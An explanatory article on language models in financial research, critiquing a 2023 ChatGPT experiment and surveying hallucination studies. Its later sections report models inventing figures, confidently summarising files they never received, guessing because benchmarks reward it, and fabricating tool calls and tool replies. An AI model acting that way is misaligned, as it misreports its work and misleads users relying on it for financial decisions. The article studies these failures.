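# Plausible but unreliable: language models in financial research, and what private data and expert review change

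## What counts as reliable financial research, and how chatbots write it

Financial research means gathering evidence about companies, markets and the economy and drawing useful conclusions from it. Most of it reaches readers as text. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to get a draft of such text from a chatbot in minutes. A chatbot is a program for conversing with a large language model, which is a statistical model of written language. To judge these drafts, a reader needs to know something about what research written by people contains, who is responsible for it, and how the model produces sentences.

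### Papers, reports and filings

An academic finance paper starts from an idea, usually a question about why prices, companies or investors behave as they do. The author reviews earlier research, describes the data, runs tests that could count for or against the idea, and reports the results. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026), a paper on why forecasters missed the 2021 surge in US inflation, follows roughly this order. It reviews earlier work on the surge and on forecasting in unstable times, re-estimates a standard model on data from the 1970s, and compares the model's forecasts with the inflation that followed. An appendix repeats the exercise with other time windows and models to check whether the result depends on the original choices. Other researchers build on such papers, and central banks, regulators and fund managers use them.

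Many papers circulate for years as working papers, versions that authors release before a journal has accepted them. Publication in a well-known series does not guarantee a paper's contents. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, states in its working papers, including *CB-LMs* (Gambacorta, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the bank's. Peer review comes later, when a journal editor sends the manuscript to other specialists, who judge its methods and contribution and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. These reviewers seldom rebuild the data or check every reference.

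An analyst's report informs a quicker decision: whether to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations* (2010), a guide for investors from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), groups analysts by employer. Sell-side analysts typically work for brokerage firms and make recommendations on the securities they cover. Buy-side analysts advise the fund managers who employ them, and independent analysts often sell their reports by subscription. A brokerage firm may earn fees from the companies its analysts cover, which gives it a reason to prefer favourable reports, and the SEC warns investors never to rely on a recommendation alone. A consultant's report similarly informs one client's decision, such as whether to acquire a company. It often stays confidential, so few outsiders can check it.

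*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts of an analyst's report: an overview of the company and its industry, a recommendation with the argument behind it, financial analysis with projections, and an assessment of risks. The rating tends to come in the first sentence, according to *Fin-Bias* (2026), and is based on financial statements, management's commentary and the conference calls in which managers discuss results. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) sorts analysts' techniques into three groups: analysis of past trends, valuation models (which estimate what a share is worth, for instance from the cash the company is expected to generate) and forecasting methods.

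Many reports also give a target price, which sums up the analyst's valuation in one figure. If the target moves from $50 to $55, the revision is the change divided by the old target, or 10%. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) describes an analyst who expects stronger revenue but weaker margins. These changes push the valuation in opposite directions and may leave the target unchanged, so a reader can't always tell from the target that the analyst's views have changed. The reasoning is in the prose, so an error there matters even when the target looks sensible.

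Anyone can specify the format of a financial report before gathering any facts, and a draft can meet every requirement of that format with the wrong numbers. *AnalysisBank* (2026), which describes a system for generating financial reports, includes a prompt (the instructions a user or developer gives a model) that specifies such a format. It requires an executive summary of three or four sentences with the main takeaway, the optimistic case and the key risk, followed by themed sections that include specific numbers, each ending with what its theme means for the investment.

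Many of the right numbers are in company filings, the documents that companies must submit to a regulator. Most US public companies file an annual report on Form 10-K and a shorter report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters. The SEC's guide *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains that an independent accountant audits the financial statements in a 10-K, while managers describe the year in their own words in management's discussion and analysis. The chief executive and the chief financial officer certify that the whole document is accurate and complete. The SEC decides which topics companies must cover, and its staff review filings, but it does not vouch for their accuracy. For most company figures, a filing is still the nearest thing to a reference answer, though companies sometimes correct their accounts later.

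### How a language model produces text

A language model calculates how likely each possible token, a word or part of a word, is to come next in a text. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is", after which a model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much lower one and "Paris" a lower one still. The software randomly draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces a ten-page report the same way, through several thousand draws.

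Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the mathematics. The probability of a whole passage of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

At each step a neural network gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score $z_v$, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

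$$P(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, with scores of 5 for "Berlin", 2 for "Bonn" and 0 for "Paris". The softmax gives them probabilities of about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%, so roughly one draw in twenty produces "Bonn". The same question can therefore get different answers on different days.

The scores depend on the model's parameters, which may number in the hundreds of billions. Training sets these parameters by running the model over an enormous collection of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0.055 if the text continues with "Berlin" and 3.055 if it continues with "Bonn". If the passage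 comes from a 1985 West German newspaper that has "Bonn", the larger penalty applies and the adjustment makes "Bonn" more likely. The calculation compares the model only with the text and doesn't check the text against a map. A high probability therefore means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it.

When thousands of documents repeat a fact, the typical statement of it is usually correct. A language model learns a lot of finance from this repetition, including accounting terms, textbook theories, the histories of large companies, and the style of research notes. It learns little or nothing about events after its training cutoff, the date its training texts end.

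After this first round of training, called pretraining, developers refine the model for particular tasks and let it use more computing power while it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvements to such post-training techniques. In *AI Agents for Economic Research*, a guide for economists, Korinek (2025) describes how developers create reasoning models by using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make a model write out intermediate steps and correct errors on the way to an answer. These models can carry out long derivations and debug complex code, but Korinek points out that they still work by predicting the next token.

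A larger change comes when the model can use tools. It has learned to output requests, such as a search query or a few lines of code. Ordinary software carries out the request and places the result in the model's context window, the text the model can process at once, and the model continues from there. Search adds material from after the training cutoff, file access adds the user's own documents, and code allows exact arithmetic. Deep-research systems chain many such steps to plan a task, collect sources and assemble a structured report.

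A forecasting exercise in Stevanović's paper shows the difference code makes. Stevanović asked two chatbots for inflation forecasts and then had each describe how it had produced them. According to Claude's description, a forecast of "4.5" is a short run of sampled tokens with no economic model behind it, while the past inflation rates came from executed Python code and are exact. Stevanović warns that the description is itself generated text and does not reveal the model's inner workings, but on this point it matches how the software works. Running code guarantees only that the calculation is exact. The model still chooses which code to run and writes the sentence that reports the output, so the answer can be wrong if, for example, the code uses the wrong column. Tools can also fail, and Korinek has more than once seen chatbots make up plausible figures when they could not reach the data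 they needed.

### Four questions about one sentence

In a report on an imaginary company, an analyst might write, "Norvale Bakeries lifted its operating margin from 8.1% to 9.4% in 2025 because its new warehouses cut distribution costs," followed by a link to a company filing. Operating margin is operating profit divided by revenue.

Most readers would find the sentence credible, because the figures have a decimal place, the gain is of an ordinary size, and companies do announce savings of this kind. Plausibility is how credible a text seems to a reader, whether or not its claims are true. A reader can judge it without opening another document. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, suggests that fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone may make false output from AI tools persuasive, but adds that the idea still needs testing.

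A claim is accurate if it matches the facts. Suppose Norvale had revenue of $1,000 million in 2025 and an operating profit of $84 million. Its operating margin was then 8.4%, and one wrong digit in the sentence has turned a slight improvement into a strong one. The sentence reads as well with the error as without it.

Grounding is the support that a supplied document gives to a statement. Suppose Norvale's full-year margin really is 9.4%, but the sentence stating it links to the 10-Q for the third quarter. That document covers the year only up to September, so it can't confirm the full-year figure, and the sentence lacks grounding. A sentence can also be grounded but false. Suppose the link leads to the right 10-K, which gives 9.4%, but Norvale later corrects its accounts because $10 million of costs belonged in 2025. Profit then falls from $94 million to $84 million, which makes the 9.4%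 figure wrong.

When Haque and colleagues score AI-written reports, they count the claims they can verify from outside evidence separately from the claims that are missing from the sources cited for them. They call the second count the hallucination rate, so a true claim adds to it if the cited source doesn't contain that claim. Shao uses "hallucination" for inaccurate or fabricated output that appears plausible. A definition that covers both uses is output stated as fact that is false or has no support in the sources the model was given. Anyone comparing two published hallucination rates needs to know which definition each one uses.

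The conclusion must also follow from the evidence. This time the margin is right and the link leads to a 10-K that contains it. Revenue stayed at $1,000 million and costs fell by $13 million. The filing mentions the new warehouses but doesn't break down costs, so the saving could have come from the warehouses or from cheaper flour. The filing doesn't show that the margin rose because of the warehouses, even if that is true. Looking up the numbers won't expose this fault, since they are all correct. Finding it takes someone who knows what else affects a bakery's margin.

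### What users and experts can add

People often suggest improving weak chatbot drafts by giving the model better material or involving a specialist. Each of these remedies can mean several different things.

Private data means material the user supplies beyond what the model learned in training. It may be confidential, like a company's unpublished accounts, or public, like a 10-K the user selected. If a draft improves after the user attaches a filing, the reason may be the document's relevance rather than its confidentiality. Without any documents, the model answers closed-book, meaning from its training alone.

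The simplest way to supply private data is to paste text into the prompt or attach a file. The text enters the context window and affects what the model generates next, without changing its parameters. Kwon, Park and colleagues (2024) call this in-context learning in *Large language models*, a BIS primer for economists, and note that the chatbot loses the material once the context is reset. The user knows which documents the model had and can check the draft against them.

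Retrieval suits collections too large to paste into a prompt. Software cuts the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the closest chunks and places them in the prompt. The model then uses them as it would pasted text, but the search can introduce another error by returning the wrong chunks. If it returns Norvale's 2024 figures for a question about 2025, the model may write a fluent summary that matches its source but covers the wrong year.

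Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's parameters by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of texts, such as a bank's past research notes. The model may then write much more like the bank's analysts. But fine-tuning alone does not add a document to the prompt, so the reader has no supplied passage to check a sentence against. It also creates a confidentiality problem. Kwon and colleagues advise against training a widely available model on private data, because the model may memorise that data.

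In expert guidance, a specialist steers the model while it drafts, for example by pointing out that a literature review never relates to the proposed test and asking the model to connect them. Expert review is when a specialist judges or checks the text after the draft is finished. Korinek compares this arrangement to a professor with a team of research assistants, whose work needs careful planning, oversight and detailed vetting.

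Guidance can make a draft more convincing without making it more accurate. The value of a review depends on which of the four questions the reviewer addresses. A finance professor might read the Norvale sentence and rate it acceptable, much as reviewers rated whole research outlines in a well-known 2023 experiment. The professor would then have judged the sentence's plausibility, but would have to open the filing to learn whether the margin was 9.4% or 8.4%.

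## The 2023 experiment with private data and expert guidance

A short article in *Finance Research Letters* popularized the idea that private data and expert input make a chatbot good at financial research. In January 2023, within two months of ChatGPT's release, *ChatGPT for (Finance) research* reported how experienced finance reviewers had rated research outlines that the chatbot wrote. It was written by Michael Dowling, a professor of finance at Dublin City University, and Brian Lucey, a professor of international finance at Trinity College Dublin.

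The subtitle, "The Bananarama Conjecture", refers to a 1982 song by Bananarama and Fun Boy Three with the line "It ain't what you do, it's the way that you do it." The conjecture is that ChatGPT, like other tools, works best when experienced people use it.

Researchers had already tried using language models for academic work. Dowling and Lucey cite a team that generated a healthcare literature review, which they found contained a lot of poor paraphrasing, and an author who had a model write a full physics paper. Dowling and Lucey present their own study as the first structured test of how far ChatGPT could help with each stage of a research project.

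### Three versions of one study

The topic was cryptocurrencies, which finance researchers had recently written a great deal about. Dowling and Lucey divided a research project into five stages. They asked ChatGPT for a research idea (about 100 words), a literature review (about 300), a description of suitable data (about 100) and a plan for testing the idea (about 200). They left out the fifth stage, the analysis of results, because ChatGPT could not then analyse data. Each study was an outline of roughly 700 words. Nobody collected the data or ran the tests, so reviewers had no findings to judge.

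ChatGPT produced three versions of the outline. For the public-data version, it used only its training data. The authors believed this data ended in 2020, which made it dated for a topic that changes as quickly as cryptocurrency.

For the abstracts version, the researchers added what they called private data, which consisted of the abstracts and reference details of 188 cryptocurrency articles that *Finance Research Letters* had published between 2021 and 2023. They pasted these into the chat window about ten at a time, told ChatGPT to store them for later use, and then told it to take them into account at each of the four stages. None of this material was confidential, since the journal had already published the articles.

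The guided version started from the output of the abstracts version. The authors read that output and told ChatGPT how to improve it, which is what "expert guidance" means here. Most often they asked it to be more specific, because it tended to hedge and generalise. They also pointed out missing links between the stages. Apart from one minor technical correction, they did not edit the text themselves.

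The authors then recruited 32 people who had reviewed for or published in finance journals, and randomly assigned each of them one version. Ten read the public-data version, twelve the abstracts version and ten the guided version. All knew that ChatGPT had written the text. They answered eight questions, two for each stage, on a scale from 1 (highly disagree) to 10 (highly agree), and could add comments. Each rating was meant to express how likely a finance journal of at least "ABS2" level was to find the text acceptable on that point. ABS is a British ranking of academic journals, and level 2 means research of an acceptable standard.

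### What the reviewers thought

These are the average ratings that Dowling and Lucey published:

| Stage and question | Public data only | With abstracts | With abstracts and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research idea: average | 7.90 | 7.32 | 7.80 |
| Academically appropriate | 8.00 | 7.45 | 7.90 |
| Useful contribution | 7.80 | 7.18 | 7.70 |
| Literature review: average | 6.74 | 6.57 | 7.45 |
| Adequately supports the research idea | 6.67 | 6.64 | 8.00 |
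| Appropriate structure and links | 6.80 | 6.50 | 6.90 |
| Data: average | 7.43 | 6.29 | 7.87 |
| Likely to help address the idea | 7.60 | 6.83 | 7.60 |
| Suitably comprehensive | 7.25 | 5.75 | 8.13 |
| Testing framework: average | 6.11 | 6.33 | 7.34 |
| Suitable for the idea and data | 7.22 | 7.08 | 7.67 |
| Innovative | 5.00 | 5.58 | 7.00 |
| Overall average | 7.05 | 6.63 | 7.62 |

In the experiment, the minimum score for a text to count as acceptable, possibly after revision, was 5.5, the middle of the scale. All three overall averages were above it, as were 23 of the 24 averages for single questions. The exception was the testing framework in the public-data version, which scored 5.00 for innovation.

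The model did best at research ideas. Dowling and Lucey suggest that an idea requires broad knowledge and new connections between existing concepts, which suits a model trained on so much text. They think it did worse at literature reviews and testing frameworks because these have to link several parts of the same study. A testing framework, for example, has to fit the idea, the earlier literature and the data. On this account, guidance helped because a researcher could see that a link was missing and ask the model for it.

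The ratings partly fit that account. Guidance did not improve the research idea, which scored slightly lower than in the public-data version. Over nine-tenths of the guided version's total gain over the public-data version came from three questions: whether the testing framework was innovative, whether the literature review supported the idea, and whether the data were comprehensive. The first two belong to the stages the authors considered difficult. But the score for the structure of the literature review, the question most directly about links, rose only from 6.80 to 6.90.

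### Private data alone lowered the average

The abstracts version had the lowest overall average, 0.42 points below the version without any supplied material. It scored lower on seven of the eight questions. Reviewers' ratings of it also varied the most on every question.

Dowling and Lucey write that this surprised them. They attribute it to ChatGPT relying too heavily on the abstracts and making less use of other helpful knowledge from its training. They suggest telling the model not to ignore public data, or choosing the supplied material more carefully. The ratings give their explanation some support. About two-thirds of the net fall comes from the two questions about data, and the largest single drop, from 7.25 to 5.75, is on whether the data were comprehensive. A model that took its data sources mainly from a set of abstracts might well propose too narrow a dataset. Still, Dowling and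 Lucey arrived at the explanation after seeing the ratings and did not test it.

Alternatively, ChatGPT may no longer have had access to the early abstracts when it wrote the outline. A chatbot can use only what fits in its context window. The abstracts were pasted in over about 19 batches, and the article reports no check that the early ones were still there. The abstracts may also have made no difference, and this outline may have come out worse by chance.

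The article's abstract nevertheless calls private data and researcher expertise "key factors in determining the quality of output", and the conclusion makes clear that this means they improve it. Only one comparison in the experiment isolates private data, and there the average went down.

The improvement came when the model had both the abstracts and expert guidance. The experiment can't separate their effects because nobody rated an outline produced with guidance but no abstracts. If such an outline had averaged 8.0, the abstracts would seem to be a hindrance even with expert guidance. If it had averaged 7.1, an expert would seem to need them to guide the model well.

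It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement required an expert. Spotting that a testing framework doesn't follow from the literature takes training in finance, but the most common request was for the chatbot to be more specific, which doesn't require that training. An outline that a non-specialist had improved over the same number of rounds would have been a useful comparison.

### How much could be chance

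ChatGPT draws its words at random, so the same prompts could have produced different outlines, but the experiment had only one outline for each version. Ratings from ten reviewers give a fair idea of how finance academics would rate that particular text, but not of how much outlines vary under the same conditions. Without many outlines of each version, it is impossible to tell whether guidance brought a real benefit or one draw was simply lucky.

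The article's statistical tests account only for the luck of which reviewers read which text. Dowling and Lucey compared the versions in pairs on each question using Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if reviewers in general would rate both texts equally. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

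The authors single out two questions on which the guided version beat the public-data version: whether the literature review "adequately supports the research idea" and whether the testing framework "seems innovative". Their table gives a p-value of 0.00 for both, which means less than 0.005, since the values are rounded to two decimal places.

Anyone can repeat the calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread around their average. On support for the research idea, the public-data version had an average of 6.67 and a standard deviation of 1.76, and the guided version had 8.00 and 1.12. Assume that all ten reviewers in each group answered. The test statistic $t$ divides the gap between the averages by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one set of reviewers to another:

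$$t=\frac{8.00-6.67}{\sqrt{\frac{1.76^2}{10}+\frac{1.12^2}{10}}}=\frac{1.33}{\sqrt{0.310+0.125}}=\frac{1.33}{0.660}\approx 2.02$$

The p-value also depends on the degrees of freedom $\nu$, which reflect how much data went into the estimate of the spread:

$$\nu=\frac{(0.310+0.125)^2}{\frac{0.310^2}{9}+\frac{0.125^2}{9}}\approx 15$$

With 15 degrees of freedom, a $t$ of 2.02 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.06, just short of the conventional threshold.

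For innovation, the averages were 5.00 and 7.00 and the standard deviations 1.63 and 1.87:

$$t=\frac{7.00-5.00}{\sqrt{\frac{1.63^2}{10}+\frac{1.87^2}{10}}}=\frac{2.00}{0.784}\approx 2.55$$

Here there are about 18 degrees of freedom and the p-value is about 0.02. That is below 0.05, but it is not 0.00.

Other p-values in the table don't match either. On support for the research idea, the public-data and abstracts versions have nearly identical averages, 6.67 and 6.64, so the p-value should be about 0.97, but the table gives 0.69. On whether the data were comprehensive, the same two versions differ by 1.50 points. That p-value should be about 0.04, but the table gives 0.08, which makes the difference look weaker than it was. Nothing in the article accounts for these mismatches.

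The number of answers is uncertain too. The average of ten whole numbers can't have more than one decimal place, so 6.67, 7.22, 7.25, 7.67 and 8.13 can't be averages of ten whole-number ratings. They would fit eight or nine answers (65 divided by 8, for instance, is 8.125). Fewer answers would weaken the evidence. With eight in each group, the two recalculated p-values rise to about 0.10 and 0.04.

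The published p-values are also not corrected for the number of tests. Three pairs of versions and eight questions make 24 comparisons. If reviewers in general would have rated all three outlines equally, about one of the 24 would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance, and four of the published p-values do. The Bonferroni correction, a simple and strict one, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so it would require a p-value below about 0.002. None of the 24 comparisons meets that standard when recalculated with groups of 10, 12 and 10. The closest, at about 0.003, is the gap between the abstracts version and the guided version on whether the data were comprehensive.

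There is moderate evidence that these reviewers preferred the guided outline on a few points, most clearly over the abstracts version. The evidence that the abstracts did harm is weaker, because none of the published p-values comparing the public-data and abstracts versions is below 0.05.

### Acceptable is not the same as accurate

None of the eight questions required reviewers to judge whether anything in the text was true. For example, they rated whether the literature review supported the idea, but they did not have to confirm that the earlier papers existed or that ChatGPT had described their findings correctly. They rated whether the data seemed comprehensive, but not whether a researcher could obtain them. If the literature review had cited a paper as evidence that Bitcoin protects investors against inflation when the paper had found the opposite, a reviewer could still have given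 the literature review an 8 and answered the question as written. Some reviewers may have checked such details anyway, but the article doesn't report any checks.

The ratings therefore measure plausibility, in the sense of how acceptable the outlines seemed to people who know what journals publish. The paper itself concludes that ChatGPT can generate "plausible-seeming research studies". The differences between stages don't measure differences in accuracy. The research idea had the highest average of the four stages in two of the three versions, but it also has the least to check, since a proposal to study something is neither true nor false, while a literature review consists almost entirely of claims about other people's work.

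Lucey and Dowling put the result more strongly when they wrote for the general public. In *Our study shows AI can produce academic papers good enough for journals*, published first in The Conversation and then in Academic Matters, they state that ChatGPT could be used to write a finance paper that a journal would accept. The reviewers had seen a 700-word outline without results, while the letter-style articles the experiment was aimed at run to 2,000 words or more. Lucey and Dowling also write that reviewers rated whether the output was "correct", but none of the eight questions in the research article matches this.

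Dowling and Lucey defend their method by arguing that peer review is how academics normally judge a contribution to research. That is a fair reason to use reviewers, and random assignment makes the comparison between the three texts more trustworthy than hand-picked examples would have been. But a journal referee normally has a finished paper with results. The reviewers here also knew that a chatbot had written the text, so some may have marked it down, and others may have been generous because they expected less from a machine. This can't easily explain the differences between versions, since all the reviewers had the same information, but it makes the comparison with a journal's standards less certain.

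The reviewers also did not rate any outlines written by people, so the experiment cannot show whether finance professors would have scored above or below the average of 7.05 on the same questions. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, later compared ideas from people and from a language model directly, controlling for other differences between the two. Their experiment involved more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Their subject was not finance, but the 2023 experiment would have needed a similar design to support a claim about how ChatGPT compares with a human researcher.

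### The case for the tool, and later work

Dowling and Lucey called the results of the guided version "frankly, very impressive" and expected GPT-4, which had not yet been released, to do better. They saw ChatGPT as an electronic research assistant. Professors at wealthy universities can pay people to search the literature and prepare data, and a cheap chatbot might give some of the same help to researchers in poorer countries. In Academic Matters, they added that it might also help graduate students and early-career academics. This argument doesn't depend on the statistics, because a researcher who uses the output as a first suggestion, and then does the reading and testing, can benefit from a good idea even if the literature review is unreliable.

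Publishers were already restricting ChatGPT, and the journal *Science* had banned text from it in submitted papers. In Academic Matters, the authors acknowledge that the tool might add to the stream of fake, plagiarised and mistaken research, since it produces plausible work "even without care". They also ask whether a researcher could honestly claim such work as their own. Their tentative answer draws on European copyright law, under which work that AI generates with enough human oversight generally belongs to the person. By that standard, the guided outline might count as the researcher's own work and the public-data outline might not. Guidance therefore affects authorship as well as quality, though a researcher can do enough work on a text to claim it as their own without making it correct.

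In December 2025 Elsevier retracted 12 other papers by Lucey because, according to Retraction Watch, he was an author of the papers and had also made the final decision to publish them as editor. Lucey accepts that he made those decisions but disputes that this is enough to justify retraction. The ChatGPT article is not on Retraction Watch's list of the 12 papers.

Later researchers have studied the same subject with newer models and different designs. The closest in approach is a study in behavioural science, which investigates how people make decisions. According to the University of Florida's *Is AI the new research scientist?* (2025), researchers there took ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini through six stages of a research project, including the documentation of results, which the 2023 experiment had to skip. They concluded that the systems were valuable assistants but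 fell short of replacing human scientists in many critical areas. Dowling and Lucey had taken a similar position on use by experienced researchers, but the Florida study doesn't test whether supplied abstracts help or whether guidance works without them. In finance, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026) went further and had newer models generate whole papers.

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) uses a firmer measure of what journals accept: their actual publication decisions. The reviewers in 2023 only estimated how acceptable an outline would be. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to judge papers in the versions presented at a meeting of the American Finance Association, then checked which of them the three leading finance journals had published within two years. The model's training data ended three months before the meeting, so it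 could not simply recall which papers had succeeded. Publication is still a measure of acceptance, and a published paper can contain errors. The same article reports that the *Journal of Finance* now allows referees to draft their reports with AI, provided they fact-check the output.

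## Why unsupported financial text reads well

The reviewers in the 2023 experiment found most of ChatGPT's text acceptable, but nobody asked them whether it was true. A language model's text can get that approval even when no source supports its claims, partly because of how developers train and test the models, and partly because of how people read.

### Form repeats, single figures often don't

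Every year thousands of US companies file 10-Ks with the same headings and similar cautious wording about the future. A model trained on these documents has many chances to learn the headings, the hedges, the way analysts cite a filing and the usual size of an operating margin. But the cash flow of a small company like the imaginary Norvale Bakeries in one quarter might appear only in a single 10-Q.

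OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses photographs of pets to explain why language models stop making some errors but not others. Given millions of labelled photos, software can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would keep making errors however advanced it was, because birthdays are essentially random. Spelling and matching parentheses follow consistent patterns, so those mistakes disappear as models grow, but rare facts follow no pattern that would let a model work them out.

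A model that doesn't know a figure can still choose one from the usual range. Suppose it has learned only that a bakery's operating margin falls between 4.0% and 13.9%, and it gives each of the hundred possible values the same probability. It will write a believable margin every time, but the correct one only about once in a hundred times.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's explanation, work out how often a pretrained model should make such errors. They start from a task that is easier than writing, which is to sort plausible statements into valid ones and errors when half are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do this if a program counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The authors prove that the model's error rate in writing is at least about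 twice its error rate in sorting:

$$\text{err}_{\text{write}}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $|E|$ the number of possible errors. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so the fraction is tiny for birthdays. The term $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards a similar match, which keeps $\delta$ small. If the model can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones at all, it misclassifies about half of them, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100% for the birthdays the model writes.

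To estimate how many facts the model has never seen, the authors count the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Alan Turing developed this method, using the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, roughly 20% of similar questions will be about a birthday the model has never seen, and it should get at least that share wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had proved a simpler version of this result, without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

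The exact result allows some slack:

$$\text{err}_{\text{write}}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

In this formula, $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $N$ is the number of training examples. If $s$ is 20%, $m$ is 364, $N$ is ten million and the model is perfectly calibrated, the minimum error rate is about 15%.

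The proof assumes that the answers are random and unrelated, like birthdays. Financial figures are more predictable, since a company's cash flow this quarter often resembles last year's. A model can therefore guess better than chance, but readers are less likely to notice an error when the figure is nearly right. Kalai and colleagues don't estimate how many financial figures appear only once. The share is probably low for a famous company's annual revenue and high for minor items in a small company's filings. If so, closed-book answers are least trustworthy for companies that few people follow.

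Language models can make errors even about information that is repeated often. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version of the paper, points out that models are known for inventing references, although real publications tend to appear in many places. It suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

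### Why a guess pays

After pretraining, developers can train a model to admit that it doesn't know something, but this often fails. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

The authors put much of the blame on how developers grade their models. On most tests a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so a guess never loses. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $k$ points. Answering pays only if

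$$p-(1-p)k>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold.) If a model is 60% likely to have Norvale's margin right, answering earns an average of 0.6 points under ordinary grading but loses an average of 0.6 points with a penalty of 3.

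Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair answer that contains factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6, and an answer that doesn't help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer with invented facts.

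The 2026 version of the paper shows how much the choice of score matters. The team gave two small OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it would score about −210 points per hundred questions, against −46 for GPT-5-mini.

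The team then told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess every time. Its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. For every hundred questions, guessing added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but it doesn't show how many of today's hallucinations come from that incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini while leaderboards still ranked models mainly by accuracy, so a developer can train a model to abstain more often and accept a slightly lower score.

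A guess also needn't sound like one. A phrase such as "approximately" or "we expect" may come from the style of analysts' reports and say little about the model's chance of being right. Software can look for hidden doubt by asking the same question several times. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, describe a measure called semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning:

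$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If four of five answers confirm that a bank's profit rose and one denies it, the entropy is about 0.50. If all five agree, it is 0, even if all five are wrong. Pesaranghader and Li warn that such measures fail completely when a model repeats the same error with high confidence. An outdated interest rate that was correct in thousands of training documents could easily produce this kind of error.

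### Answers about files the model never received

When a user attaches a 10-K and asks for a summary, the model receives only what other software extracts from the file and places in the context window, though the user usually assumes it has the document. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to the chatbot Claude, describes several ways this process can fail without a warning. A scanned PDF may contain an image of the pages but no text, the software may cut off a long file, or a link may lead to a login page. The model still receives the request and can write a typical summary from the file name and its general knowledge of such reports.

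Such a summary is more misleading than an ordinary factual error because it implies that the model has read the filing. If the company is famous, some of the figures may be correct because the model learned them in training, but they still did not come from the filing.

Developers test for this by withholding information the model needs to answer. OpenAI, for example, removed the images from prompts that asked about them. Its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and the later GPT-5 did so 9% of the time, according to Hetzscholdt.

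Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested its models for hallucination with two sets of 500 prompts. One set referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled blanks. The other required tools the model didn't have, such as file access or a database query tool. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 93.8% of the missing-material prompts and 84.8% of the missing-tool prompts. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 avoided hallucinating on only 26.0% of the missing-tool prompts, down from 35.1% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The earlier models frequently wrote both a request to a tool and the tool's supposed reply, as if a database had returned real results. In financial research, the invented reply might be a table of share prices.

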